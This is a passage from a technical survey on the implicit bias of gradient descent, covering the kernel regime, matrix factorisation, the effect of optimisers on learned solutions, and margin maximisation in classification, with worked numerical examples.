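The factor xᵢᵀxⱼ comes from the slopes. The other factor is the probability that a randomly drawn unit is active on both inputs, because a training step on one input changes the output on the other only through units active on both. The matrix is invertible as long as no two training inputs are parallel.

Let λᵢ and vᵢ be the eigenvalues and the unit-length eigenvectors of H∞. If the starting weights are small and the network is wide enough, the length of the vector of training errors after k steps is close to

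√( Σᵢ (1 − ηλᵢ)^(2k) (vᵢᵀy)² )

The labels therefore split into n components, which the network learns at different speeds. Components with large eigenvalues disappear from the error much faster than those with small eigenvalues.

For two training inputs at an angle of 10°, for example, the matrix H∞ has 0.5 on its diagonal and about 0.465 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are about 0.965 in the direction (1, 1) and 0.035 in the direction (1, −1), so the error decays about 28 times as fast when both labels are 1 as when they are 1 and −1. Similar inputs with equal labels are easy to fit because a gradient step on either one also reduces the error on the other.

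The same matrix determines how far the weights travel. As in linear regression, the change in the weights is a linear combination of feature vectors, and its squared length is approximately

yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y

For the two inputs above, this is about 2.1 with equal labels and 57 with opposite ones. A network that ends close to its starting weights belongs to a limited set of functions. Arora and colleagues measure the size of that set by how well its members can match random signs on n examples. They conclude that, with high probability, the expected loss on new data is at most

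√( 2yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y / n ) + a term of order √(log(n/(λ₀δ))/n)

where λ₀ is a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The loss here must lie between 0 and 1 and change no faster than the prediction. The bound does not depend on the width of the network, and anyone can compute its main term from the training set before training starts.

For many simple targets, the bound shrinks with more data. If the labels are c(βᵀx)^p, where p is 1 or an even number, then yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y is at most (3p|c|·‖β‖^p)² for any number of examples n, so the bound's main term falls like 1/√n. The same holds for sums of such functions, which include quadratic functions and some smooth functions with infinitely many terms.

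For labels that are random signs, by contrast, yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y is at least 2n on average, because the diagonal entries of H∞ are all 1/2. Substituting 2n into the main term of the bound gives 2, which is useless for a loss that never exceeds 1. Bartlett and colleagues pointed out this weakness, which means that the bound cannot explain benign overfitting.

Arora and colleagues ran experiments on 10,000 training images from two classes of CIFAR-10, and on the same number from two classes of MNIST. The networks had 10,000 hidden units and started with κ = 0.01. The true labels lay mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, while random labels were spread almost evenly over all of them. Gradient descent fitted the true labels faster than the random ones, and it was slowest on labels constructed to lie along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. When they replaced a growing share of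 the labels with random ones, the main term of the bound rose almost in step with the test error.

These networks were far narrower than the theorems require. The result on training speed requires a width that grows at least as fast as n⁷, which is 10²⁸ for 10,000 examples before including the other factors. The agreement therefore supports the kernel picture for these networks, but the proofs do not explain it.

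### Near-shortest paths

A network can stay near its starting weights without being almost linear. In *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning*, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2018) examine how much of the nearest-solution result still holds in that case. They require that, within a certain distance of θ₀, all singular values of the Jacobian (the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the n training outputs) lie between two positive numbers α and β, and that the Jacobian not change too much. They allow it to change by a fixed amount, such as α²/(2β), whereas the linearisation results need the change to go to zero.

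Let E be the length of the initial vector of training errors. Moving the weights a distance s changes the outputs by at most βs, so every exact fit is at least E/β from the starting weights. Gradient descent reduces the error at a guaranteed rate, and Oymak and Soltanolkotabi prove that its path to zero loss has length at most 4E/α. The path length, and therefore the distance from start to end, is at most 4β/α times the distance from the start to the nearest global minimum. Smaller steps improve this factor to β/α. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi also prove similar behaviour for stochastic gradient descent.

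The guarantee can be loose even in small problems. For the two inputs at 10° in a very wide network, gradient descent ends almost exactly at the nearest solution, since the network is nearly linear. But β/α is about 5.3, so the guarantee would allow it to end up to 21 times as far from the start as that solution. More data usually make this factor larger, because they tend to increase β and reduce α. The guarantee also covers only distance, and two solutions equally far from the start can lie in different directions and make different predictions.

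### Do useful networks train this way?

Chizat and colleagues object that lazy training comes from the scale of a model's output rather than from its number of weights. If almost any smooth model has an initial output of zero and we multiply its output by a large constant, tiny changes in the weights are enough to fit the data, and the model behaves like its linearisation. Width has this effect only because of the factor 1/√m. With a factor of 1/m instead, each unit has to move a substantial distance however wide the network is. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) likewise stresses that infinite width does not necessarily lead to lazy training.

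To test whether lazy training explains the success of image networks, Chizat and colleagues multiplied the output of a VGG-11 network by increasing constants. As the constant grew, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell and then levelled off, while nearly all ReLU units stayed active on the same inputs as at the start of training. Chizat and colleagues then compared widened networks trained in the usual way with versions whose output was multiplied by 10⁷.

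| CIFAR-10 | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, usual training | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11, linearised | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet-18, usual training | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet-18, linearised | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The linearised networks did worse than linear methods with fixed features, either hand-designed or random, which reached 82% to 84%. But they also failed to fit the training images, because their kernels had many very small eigenvalues, which makes training extremely slow. Much of the gap therefore comes from incomplete training rather than a worse global minimum. In other work, Arora and co-authors reached 77.4% with an architecture designed for the kernel regime.

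These results do not contradict those of Lee and colleagues, because Chizat and colleagues accept that sufficiently wide networks become lazy. They argue that the networks that perform well are far from that limit. Lee and colleagues also write that some layers of modern networks may operate far from the linearised regime, and cite evidence that the effect of infinite width on performance depends on the architecture. Infinitely wide networks often match or beat finite ones among fully connected networks, but do worse than finite convolutional networks without pooling.

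Recent theoretical work mostly treats the kernel regime as a solvable special case. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) calls it elegant but conceptually limited, because a fixed kernel cannot describe how a network reorganises its internal representations. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* concludes more bluntly that the regime "cannot be the crux of deep learning". *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) instead uses the kernel at the trained weights, so the effective dimension, roughly the number of directions that matter to the fit, can fall during training, unlike with a fixed kernel.

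The theory is better suited to fine-tuning, where training starts from a model that has already learned useful features and may need only small changes. According to *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026), experiments support the linear approximation for pretrained language models. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues are more cautious in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026), because earlier experiments found that ordinary fine-tuning is not always close to linear. They add a penalty that pulls the weights back towards their pretrained values.

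Their main tests used RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million weights, and trained only small added matrices. On a sentiment task, a penalty of strength 10 cut the distance the weights moved from 2.52 to 0.34, while accuracy fell only from 91.6% to 91.2%. The gap between the model's outputs and those of its linearisation fell much less, from 2.79 to 2.30, and a very weak penalty increased it to 3.40. Staying close to the starting weights therefore made the model only somewhat more linear.

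Nonnenmacher and colleagues suggest a way to apply the theory to networks that do learn features. If training converges, the weights eventually stay close to their value θ_T at some step T, so one can expand the network around θ_T instead of θ₀. Plain gradient descent then ends near the exact fit closest to θ_T, provided the kernel matrix at step T is invertible. The starting weights and the optimiser still influence the result through θ_T, but explaining the earlier steps, in which the features changed, requires a different theory.

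## Networks that learn features: deep matrix factorisation and the size of the starting weights

Outside the kernel regime, the slopes that act as a network's features change during training, so no fixed kernel determines where training ends. Some models with changing features are still simple enough to solve. The simplest are linear in the input, so they can compute only the functions that linear regression can. But they multiply weights together, as deep networks do, and that is enough to change which exact fit gradient descent reaches.

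### Squared weights

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, study a linear model whose weight vector is

β = u² − v²

where the squares apply to each entry separately. The model predicts βᵀx, and training adjusts u and v. Every entry of u and v starts at α, so β starts at zero whatever the size of α.

Suppose the current error on an example x is e. With very small steps, uᵢ changes at the rate −2exᵢuᵢ and vᵢ at the rate 2exᵢvᵢ, so each weight grows or shrinks in proportion to its current size. After training on a single example, the solution is

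βᵢ = 2α² sinh(c xᵢ)

where sinh(z) = (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ)/2 and c is the number that makes the model fit the label. For large α, a small c is enough. Since sinh(z) is close to z for small z, β is then almost proportional to x, as in ordinary linear regression from zero. For small α, c must be large, and the exponential strongly favours the largest entry of x.

In the running example, with input (1, 2) and label 5, this gives:

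| α | β after training | Prediction on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1.000, 2.000) | 1.000 |
| 1 | (0.925, 2.038) | 0.925 |
| 0.1 | (0.155, 2.422) | 0.155 |
| 0.01 | (0.016, 2.492) | 0.016 |

As α grows, the solution approaches (1, 2), the exact fit with the smallest Euclidean norm. As α shrinks, it approaches (0, 2.5), the exact fit with the smallest ℓ₁ norm. Every row uses the same training data, optimiser and initial function.

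For any number of examples, Woodworth and colleagues prove that if training with very small steps reaches zero loss, it ends at the exact fit that minimises

Σᵢ α² q(βᵢ/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z · arcsinh(z/2)

For small z, q(z) is close to z²/4, so with a large α the sum is proportional to the squared Euclidean norm. For large z, q(z) grows like |z| log|z|, and as α tends to zero the sum becomes proportional to the ℓ₁ norm. No kernel can favour a small ℓ₁ norm, because kernels always lead to quadratic measures of size.

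In linear regression, gradient descent converges to the solution nearest the starting weights, but it doesn't do so here. For α = 1, the nearest values of u and v that fit the label give a prediction of about 0.82 on (1, 0), while the values gradient descent reaches give about 0.92.

The relative sizes of the starting weights matter only if those weights are not too small. Suppose the entries of u and v for the first coordinate start twice as large as those for the second. Training ends at (2.5, 1.25), the solution that the preconditioner diag(4, 1) gave, if the starting weights are very large, but still ends at (0, 2.5) if they are very small.

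How small α has to be depends on the data. If the training input were (1.8, 2), the exact fit with the smallest ℓ₁ norm would still be (0, 2.5), but the two weights would grow at nearly the same rate. Bringing the first weight down to 0.025 would take an α of about 10⁻¹⁰. With cubes in place of squares, which corresponds to three layers instead of two, an α of about 0.04 would be enough. Woodworth and colleagues prove that the two limits do not change with depth, for any depth of two or more. But two-layer models can require an exponentially small α to get close to the ℓ₁ solution, while deeper models get close at a much larger α.

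A small start helps when few of the true weights are nonzero. With d weights, r of them nonzero, and Gaussian inputs, the number of examples needed grows like r log d from a small start and in proportion to d from a large one. But a small start also slows training, as it does in wide networks.

### Completing a matrix

The same question arises in matrix completion, the task of filling in the missing entries of a table, such as users' ratings of films they have not seen. The observed entries act as training examples and the missing ones as test examples. Infinitely many matrices agree with the observed entries, so recovering the missing entries requires an assumption, usually that the matrix has low rank.

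Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern is a column of numbers times a row of numbers, both scaled to length 1, multiplied by a positive number called its singular value. The rank is the number of patterns needed. In a ratings table of rank one, every user's ratings are proportional to the same list.

Gradient descent applied directly to the matrix entries would never change the missing ones, because they do not affect the loss. Matrix factorisation instead writes the matrix as a product W = W₂W₁ and trains both factors, which is equivalent to training a two-layer linear network. If the factors' shared dimension is large enough, their product can be any matrix, so the factorisation does not limit the rank.

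Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, found that gradient descent recovers low-rank matrices even when the factors don't limit the rank. In one experiment, they tried to reconstruct a symmetric 50 × 50 matrix of rank two, which has 1,275 free entries, from 300 random weighted sums of its entries. With full-size factors, small steps and a start close to zero, gradient descent came close to the true matrix. The nuclear norm of its solutions (the sum of their singular values) was also close to the smallest possible for a matrix that fits those sums.

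They conjectured that gradient descent always converges to the exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm as the steps and the starting weights shrink. This would extend the ℓ₁ result from weights to singular values. They proved it for the case where the measurement matrices commute, meaning that AB = BA for any two of them, and training starts at a multiple of the identity matrix. The patterns then stay fixed during training, and the problem reduces to a model with squared weights. The matrices for observations of single entries generally do not commute, so the proof does not cover matrix completion.

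Whether the starting weights count as small depends on the width. Suppose the factors have inner dimension k and independent random entries, and let σ be the typical size of an entry in their initial product. Woodworth and colleagues find that σ√k determines the outcome. They prove this for commuting measurements in the limit of large k, and their matrix completion experiments show the same pattern. When k = 10,000 and σ = 0.01, σ√k equals 1, so the model falls between the two extremes even though its initial output is close to zero.

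### How depth changes the growth of singular values

Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, a separate paper from the one on wide two-layer networks, extend the factorisation to N layers, W = W_N ⋯ W₂W₁. They show that each singular value σ then changes at the rate

dσ/dt = N σ^(2−2/N) g

where g measures how quickly the loss falls as that pattern grows. The formula assumes very small steps and balanced layers, which means that neighbouring layers start with matching singular values and directions. Starts close to zero satisfy this approximately.

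The exponent comes from the chain rule. If the N layers share a singular value σ equally, each contributes a factor a, so σ = a^N. The slope of the loss with respect to one layer's factor contains the product of the other N−1 factors, so a changes at the rate a^(N−1) g. The singular value changes at N a^(N−1) times that rate, which is N a^(2N−2) g, or N σ^(2−2/N) g.

If two patterns with singular values 1 and 0.01 would reduce the loss equally fast, both grow at the same speed with one layer. With two layers, the larger grows 100 times as fast as the smaller, with three about 460 times, and with four 1,000 times. Small singular values therefore barely move while large ones grow quickly, and the difference in speed increases with depth.

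The network therefore learns patterns one at a time. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, illustrate this with a two-layer factorisation and a fully observed matrix. If every singular value starts at a small number s, a singular value with target μ stays near zero until about time log(1/s)/(2μ), then rises rapidly to μ. For targets of 2 and 1 and s = 10⁻⁶, the singular values rise at times of about 3.5 and 6.9. At time 5 they are 1.99 and 0.02, so the product of the two layers is close to rank one.

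When entries are missing, this order can affect the final result, because training may fit the observed entries before further patterns have grown. Arora and colleagues tested this on random 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and 10, comparing full-size factorisations of two, three or four layers with the exact fit that has the smallest nuclear norm. All the methods recovered the true matrix when many entries were observed. With fewer observed entries, the factorisations reconstructed the missing ones more accurately than the nuclear-norm solution did, and three or four layers did better than two.

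In those cases the factorisations reached solutions with a larger nuclear norm than the minimum-nuclear-norm solution but a lower effective rank. Effective rank is a continuous measure of how many singular values are substantial. Smaller starting weights brought the two-layer results closer to the deeper ones but did not visibly change the three-layer results, which is consistent with the effect of depth in the model with squared weights.

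These experiments are evidence against the conjecture but do not refute it, because the conjecture concerns the limit as the starting weights approach zero. Arora and colleagues also found that the existing theory could not explain the effect of depth, because the proof for commuting measurements extends to any number of layers and gives the solution with the smallest nuclear norm at every depth. They suspected that no norm could describe the solutions in general.

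### Norm or rank

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, confirmed this suspicion with a 2 × 2 matrix whose top left entry, w, is missing. The top right and bottom left entries are 1, and the bottom right entry is 0. An exact fit has nuclear norm √(w² + 4), which is smallest at w = 0.

Every exact fit has determinant w · 0 − 1 · 1 = −1. But with balanced layers and very small steps, the determinant of the product matrix never changes sign during training. Suppose it starts positive, and let δ be the model's current value for the bottom right entry. Then wδ must exceed the product of the model's values for the other two observed entries, which approaches 1. As δ shrinks towards 0, w must grow at least as fast as 1/δ, so w is at least about 100 by the time δ is 0.01.

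Every norm of the matrix therefore grows without limit as the loss approaches zero, while the matrix gets closer to rank one. An exact fit with w = 100 has singular values of about 100 and 0.01, whereas at w = 0 both equal 1. Common random starts give a positive determinant with probability one half, and scaling the start down does not change the determinant's sign.

The example still works if the observed zero is only approximate. If that entry is 0.01, the nuclear norm is smallest at w = 0.01, but a run that starts with a positive determinant can fit the data only if w is at least 100. The theorem alone does not guarantee that the loss reaches zero. Razin and Cohen prove that it does for two layers that start at a small multiple of the identity matrix, and observe it in experiments with other starting weights and depths.

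The conjecture of Gunasekar and colleagues assumes that training converges to an exact fit, so the 2 × 2 example, in which w diverges, does not strictly contradict it. Li and colleagues give an example that meets this assumption, using a symmetric 4 × 4 matrix whose observed entries are 1 and 100. One exact fit has rank two and a nuclear norm of 400, and another has rank one and a nuclear norm of 20,002. From vanishingly small starting weights, gradient descent converges to the rank-one matrix despite its larger nuclear norm, which refutes the conjecture.

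Li and colleagues describe gradient descent from a start near zero as greedy low-rank learning. Near the zero matrix, the pattern that reduces the loss fastest grows exponentially faster than the others, so the product of the weight matrices is almost rank one. Training then approaches a point where no nearby rank-one matrix has a lower loss. If the matrix at that point does not fit the data, the pattern that now reduces the loss fastest starts to grow, and training approaches a point of rank two. This continues until the matrix fits. The procedure favours low rank, but because it is greedy, it need not find the lowest rank that fits the data.

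For symmetric two-layer factorisations, they prove that training follows this path in the first phase if one pattern is clearly strongest at the start. Their proof for the later phases needs further technical assumptions, and for deeper factorisations it covers only the early part of training when the weights start at a multiple of the identity matrix. In experiments on a 20 × 20 matrix of rank three with 30% of its entries observed, gradient descent followed the greedy path more closely as the starting weights were made smaller, for all 20 random seeds.

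Where these results hold, the random seed has almost no effect on the product matrix if the starting weights are small. In the limit of small starting weights, different starting points lead to the same path, up to a shift in time, although the factors can still differ. Razin and Cohen's example falls outside the theorem because two patterns tie at the start. The seed still affects the outcome in their example through the sign of the determinant, however small the starting weights are.

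### Other optimisers

The slow growth of small singular values depends on gradient descent as well as on the factorisation. In *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace*, Sabanayagam and Lucey (2026) derive growth equations for several other optimisers. They assume that every entry is observed and that the layers are balanced, with patterns that match the target's from the start.

Muon is an optimiser that developers of large language models have begun to use. In its idealised form, it keeps the singular vectors of each layer's gradient but sets all the singular values to 1. In a factorisation with L layers, while a singular value σ of the product matrix is below its target, it grows at the rate L σ^(1−1/L), regardless of the target. Singular values that start at the same size therefore grow together, and those with smaller targets reach them first, whereas gradient descent learns those with larger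 targets first.

Muon also makes the size of the starting weights less important. Suppose a two-layer network has a singular value with a target of 1. If that value starts at 10⁻⁸ instead of 10⁻⁴, gradient descent takes twice as long to bring it to 0.5, whereas Muon takes only about 1% longer.

Muon reduces the singular value of a pattern absent from the target to exactly zero in a finite time, while under gradient descent it shrinks ever more slowly, so Muon's preference for low rank is not simply weaker. Other optimisers can behave in either way depending on their settings. K-FAC, an approximation to natural gradient descent, removes the delay that the factorisation causes, but damping restores it for small singular values. Adam resembles gradient descent when gradients are much smaller than the constant it adds for numerical stability, and behaves more like Muon when they are much larger.

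When every entry is observed, only one matrix has zero loss, so in this theory the optimisers take different paths to the same matrix. If training stops early, the result depends on the path. Sabanayagam and Lucey report that the differences persist in experiments with too few observations to determine the matrix. In that setting, the differences can also affect which exact fit training reaches.

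### Nonlinear networks

For networks with nonlinear units, theorems of this kind cover only special cases. Factorising a tensor, an array with more than two dimensions, corresponds to training a certain kind of nonlinear network. In Razin and Cohen's experiments on tensor factorisation, gradient descent again tended towards low rank, suitably defined for tensors. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) also treats rank as a more useful guide than norms.

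Woodworth and colleagues trained deep ReLU networks and found that standard initialisations put them at the edge of the kernel regime. As in the model with squared weights, changing the distribution of the starting weights altered the results when those weights were large but not when they were small. These findings are experimental, and no formula like the one for β = u² − v² explains them.

Two theoretical results from 2026 concern networks that all learn the same function but can represent it in different ways. Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues (2026), in *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks*, study two-layer networks whose units square their inputs. A target network with the same form supplies the labels. Such a network cannot identify the target's individual units, because, for example,

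x₁² + x₂² = ((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² + ((x₁ − x₂)/√2)²

Rotating the matrix of hidden weights leaves the output unchanged. If the target has three units and the trained network has six, the weights that exactly reproduce the target form a 12-dimensional set.

Bocchi and colleagues show that training ends at the point of this set nearest to the starting weights. A quantity computed from the overlaps between the network's weights and the target's stays constant during training and can be used to identify the end point in advance. The derivation assumes a very large input dimension, a small learning rate and a fresh example at every step. The nearest-solution rule can therefore hold for a network that learns features, although it fails for the model with squared weights.

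Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026), in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, prove a result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Gaussian inputs and a linear target. Two ReLU units pointing in opposite directions can compute a linear function, since max{0, t} − max{0, −t} = t. To compute x₁, a network can use one such pair along (1, 0), or two pairs that compute (x₁ + x₂)/2 and (x₁ − x₂)/2. With four or more units, there are infinitely many exact representations in which the units do not point along the target's direction. Training that started at any of them would stay there, because the error is zero on every input.

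If the random starting weights are small enough, however, stochastic gradient descent turns every unit towards the target's direction or its opposite, depending on the sign of the unit's output weight. While the network's output is still close to zero, the error is almost exactly minus the target. Averaged over Gaussian inputs, the resulting updates push all units whose output weights share a sign in the same direction, wherever those units point. The units then grow until the network fits the target, and this growth provably does not undo the alignment.

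The seed still determines how much each unit contributes. Among units of the same sign, each unit's final contribution is nearly proportional to the square of an average measured at the start. This is the average of the size of the unit's output weight and the component of its hidden weights along its eventual direction. If two such units start with averages in the ratio 1 to 1.5, they end up providing about 31% and 69% of their combined contribution. In experiments with 4, 16 and 64 units and 20 runs at each width, the logarithms of the predicted and observed shares had a correlation of at least 0.948.

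In both settings, training produces the same function for every seed, up to a small error, but the weights still depend on their starting values. The ReLU theorem guarantees a close fit after a finite number of steps but does not establish where further training would lead. The cases of larger starting weights and more complicated targets remain open. On other data, early alignment can leave a network unable to fit its training set even when the starting weights are small, as Boursier and Flammarion's example shows.

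## Classification: which boundary between the classes is reached

Cross-entropy loss has no global minimum at finite weights if the model can classify every training example correctly. With two classes, labelled 1 and −1, a linear model computes the score θᵀx for an input x and predicts the sign of that score.

Suppose the training data are separable, meaning that some vector θ* gives every training example a score with the correct sign. (Such a vector always exists if the training inputs are linearly independent, because the model can then fit any labels.) A step in the direction θ* lowers the loss on every example, whatever the current weights are, so the gradient is never zero. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues prove in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that gradient descent with small enough steps drives the loss to zero, which can only happen if the weights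 grow without limit.

Multiplying θ by a positive number does not change any predicted class, so the direction of θ alone determines the boundary between the classes, which is the set of inputs whose score is zero. Usually infinitely many directions separate the training data.

### The maximum-margin boundary

The margin of θ is the smallest value of yᵢθᵀxᵢ/‖θ‖ over the training examples. With the Euclidean norm, it is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. Soudry and colleagues prove that gradient descent converges to the direction with the largest margin, for every separable data set and every starting point. An older method, the support vector machine, finds the same direction explicitly by solving

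minimise ‖θ‖² subject to yᵢθᵀxᵢ ≥ 1 for every i

The weights converge to the maximum-margin direction because the loss has an exponential tail. Once the scores are large, an example with score s contributes to the gradient in proportion to e^(−s), so an example with a score of 20 contributes about 22,000 times as much as one with a score of 30. As the weights grow, only the examples closest to the boundary still contribute significantly, so the weights approach a positive combination of those examples and the starting weights become negligible. A vector that separates the data and is a positive combination of only the closest examples satisfies the optimality conditions of the support vector machine problem, so it points in the maximum-margin direction.

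If θ̂ is the solution of that problem, the weights after t steps are

θ(t) = θ̂ log t + ρ(t)

where the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all data sets. The loss falls like 1/t, but the error in the direction falls only like 1/log t. Halving that error takes roughly the square of the number of steps.

In the running example, with input (1, 2) and label 1, gradient descent only adds multiples of (1, 2) to the weights, so the part of the starting weights orthogonal to the input again doesn't change. That part permanently affects the predictions in regression, because the rest of the weights stops growing. In classification the multiple of (1, 2) keeps growing, so the direction of the weights tends to (1, 2) from any start.

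Gradient descent can take a very long time to approach the limiting boundary. The direction (1, 2) gives the input (2, −1.5) a score of −1. From zero weights, gradient descent puts this input in the negative class after one step. From (3, 0), the input's score starts at 6 and turns negative only when the training example's score passes 33. With a learning rate of 0.1, that takes about 4 × 10¹⁴ steps, by which time the loss is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. The input (2, −1) lies exactly on the limiting boundary, so its score never changes and the starting weights determine its class.

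However, Vardi describes a proof by Ohad Shamir that much shorter training gives a large margin on most of the training examples, which is enough for good generalisation.

Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Between 400 and 4,000 passes over the data, the training error fell from 0.07% to zero and the validation error fell slightly, from 9.1% to 8.9%, while the validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18. The theory predicts this rise, because growing weights increase the network's confidence in its remaining wrong predictions. The validation loss is therefore a poor guide to when to stop training.

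Momentum did not change the limit in experiments, and later work proved that mini-batches do not change it either. But if the tail of the loss decays like a power of the score instead of exponentially, gradient descent does not in general reach the maximum margin.

### Margins in other norms

Gradient descent takes the step that lowers the loss fastest per unit of Euclidean distance. Steepest descent does the same for any chosen norm. Measuring a step by its largest absolute entry gives sign descent, which uses only the signs of the gradient's entries and moves every weight by the same amount. Measuring it by the sum of its absolute entries gives coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the steepest slope.

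In their work on optimisation geometry, Gunasekar and colleagues prove that steepest descent in a given norm maximises the margin measured in that norm. The result holds from any starting point, assuming separable data, the exponential loss Σᵢ e^(−yᵢθᵀxᵢ) and small enough steps. For very small steps the argument is short. Let γ be the largest possible margin, attained by a vector θ* of norm 1.

- Moving one unit of distance in the direction θ* raises every score by at least γ, so it lowers log L by at least γ. Steepest descent lowers it at least as fast. After a distance s, log L is at most log L₀ − γs, where L₀ is the initial loss.
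- The loss is at least e^(−q), where q is the smallest score, so q is at least γs − log L₀.
- The norm of the weights is at most ‖θ₀‖ + s.

The margin is therefore at least (γs − log L₀)/(s + ‖θ₀‖), which tends to γ as the distance s grows. The starting point affects this bound only through the constants log L₀ and ‖θ₀‖, so it does not change the limit.

In the running example, the choice of norm changes the boundary:

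| Method | Measure of size | Limiting direction | Score of (2, −1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Euclidean norm | (1, 2) | −1 |
| Sign descent | Largest absolute weight | (1, 1) | 0.5 |
| Coordinate descent | Sum of absolute weights | (0, 1) | −1.5 |

All three classify the training example correctly, but gradient descent and sign descent put (2, −1.5) in opposite classes.

No such simple rule holds for squared error. Gunasekar and colleagues show that the end point of steepest descent in regression can depend on the step size, and that even as the step size goes to zero, it may not be the exact fit closest to the starting point in the chosen norm. Fixed preconditioners are an exception, because the same quadratic norm determines which solution is reached in both regression and classification.

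Even with the exponential loss, the limiting direction of AdaGrad can depend on the starting weights and the step size. On separable data, the gradients shrink so quickly that the sum of their squares in AdaGrad's denominator stays finite, so the first few steps permanently affect how it scales each weight's updates.

### Adam on linear models

Adam divides a running average of the gradient by √v + ε, where v is the running average of squared gradients and ε is a small constant for numerical stability. When gradients change slowly and are much larger than ε, this ratio is close to 1 or −1 for every weight, as in sign descent. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam with ε = 0 maximises the max-norm margin, which is the margin measured by the largest absolute weight. The proof covers linear models trained on all examples at every step with a decaying learning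 rate.

Earlier analyses with a positive ε had instead found that Adam maximises the Euclidean margin. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) shows that one run can display both behaviours. As the loss falls, the gradients shrink far below ε, and Adam starts to behave like gradient descent. By then the weights have grown to a size of order log(1/ε) in a direction close to that of the maximum max-norm margin, and turning such a large vector takes a long time.

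If the learning rate falls like t^(−a) with a between 1/3 and 1, the updates change from one type to another after a number of steps of order [log(1/ε)]^(1/(1−a)). For a = 1/2 and the common default ε = 10⁻⁸, that is about 340 times a constant that depends on the problem. The number of steps needed to get substantially closer to the maximum Euclidean margin grows as a power of 1/ε. When a = 1, the number of steps before the updates change type also grows as a power of 1/ε, and getting substantially closer to the maximum Euclidean margin takes exponentially longer. These results assume full batches and a sufficiently small ε.

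In the running example, suppose that Adam starts from zero with ε = 10⁻⁸ and that its moving averages closely follow the current gradient. The classifier then assigns the input (2, −1.5) to the positive class until the loss falls to about 10⁻¹⁵, and to the negative class afterwards. Few people would train for that long, so the max-norm description is the relevant one in practice in this example.

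Small batches can remove this effect. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) studies Adam with one example per step, in a fixed cyclic order, with ε = 0. The average v now contains the squared gradients of single examples. Their sum differs from the square of the summed gradient, so the ratio no longer reduces to a sign.

When all entries of each input have the same absolute value, Adam trained on one example at a time converges to the maximum Euclidean margin, while full-batch Adam converges to the maximum max-norm margin. An example is the data set (1, 1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2, −2), (3, 3, −3, −3) and (4, −4, 4, −4), all with label 1. Each example adds the same amount for every weight to v, Adam's running average of squared gradients. Single-example Adam therefore divides every weight's step by the same number, which makes it behave like gradient descent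 with a varying step size. The proof for single examples assumes that the loss tends to zero and that the learning rate falls like t^(−a), with a above 2/3 and at most 1.

For general data, Baek and colleagues analyse a simplified algorithm that approximates Adam when v, the running average of squared gradients, has a very long memory. If the direction of the algorithm's parameter vector converges, it maximises a margin in a weighted Euclidean norm whose weights depend on the data. Signum, which is sign descent with momentum, keeps its max-norm bias at every batch size if the momentum is strong enough. Plain stochastic gradient descent also has the same limit at every batch size, so Adam's sensitivity to batch size comes from the way it scales its steps.

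### Networks: a stationary point of the margin problem

A network is homogeneous of degree L if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by c^L. ReLU networks with L layers, no biases and no skip connections have this property. Scaling the weights again leaves the predicted classes unchanged, so one can ask which direction of the full weight vector has the largest margin. The corresponding problem is

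minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢf(θ, xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) and later work showed that once the loss is small enough, gradient descent with very small steps converges in direction to a stationary point of this problem. Such a point satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, so θ is a combination, with non-negative coefficients, of the gradients of yᵢf(θ, xᵢ) for the examples where the constraint is tight. In the linear case, these conditions guarantee the maximum margin. In a nonlinear network, every solution must satisfy them, but Vardi stresses that a point that satisfies them need not be even a local optimum.

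Initialisation can then matter again, even in the limit. An example is a network with two ReLU units and positive output weights, trained on the running example plus the input (2, −1.5), also with label 1. The two inputs are about 100° apart.

| Start | Limit | ½‖θ‖² | Score of (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both units point the same way and are active on both examples | Both units point along (0.64, 0.18) | 0.66 | 0 |
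| Each unit points along a different example | Each unit keeps its own example | 0.85 | 0.2 |

The last two columns use weights scaled so that the smallest training score is 1. Both limits satisfy the KKT conditions, but the first has the smaller norm and hence the larger margin. From the second start, each unit is inactive on the other example and moves further from activating on it as the unit grows, so gradient descent can't reach the solution with the larger margin.

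*On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021) shows that, when the other layers stay fixed, a layer is a local optimum if no unit in that layer or above receives an input of exactly zero on any training example. The layer may not be a global optimum.

### How architecture changes the measure

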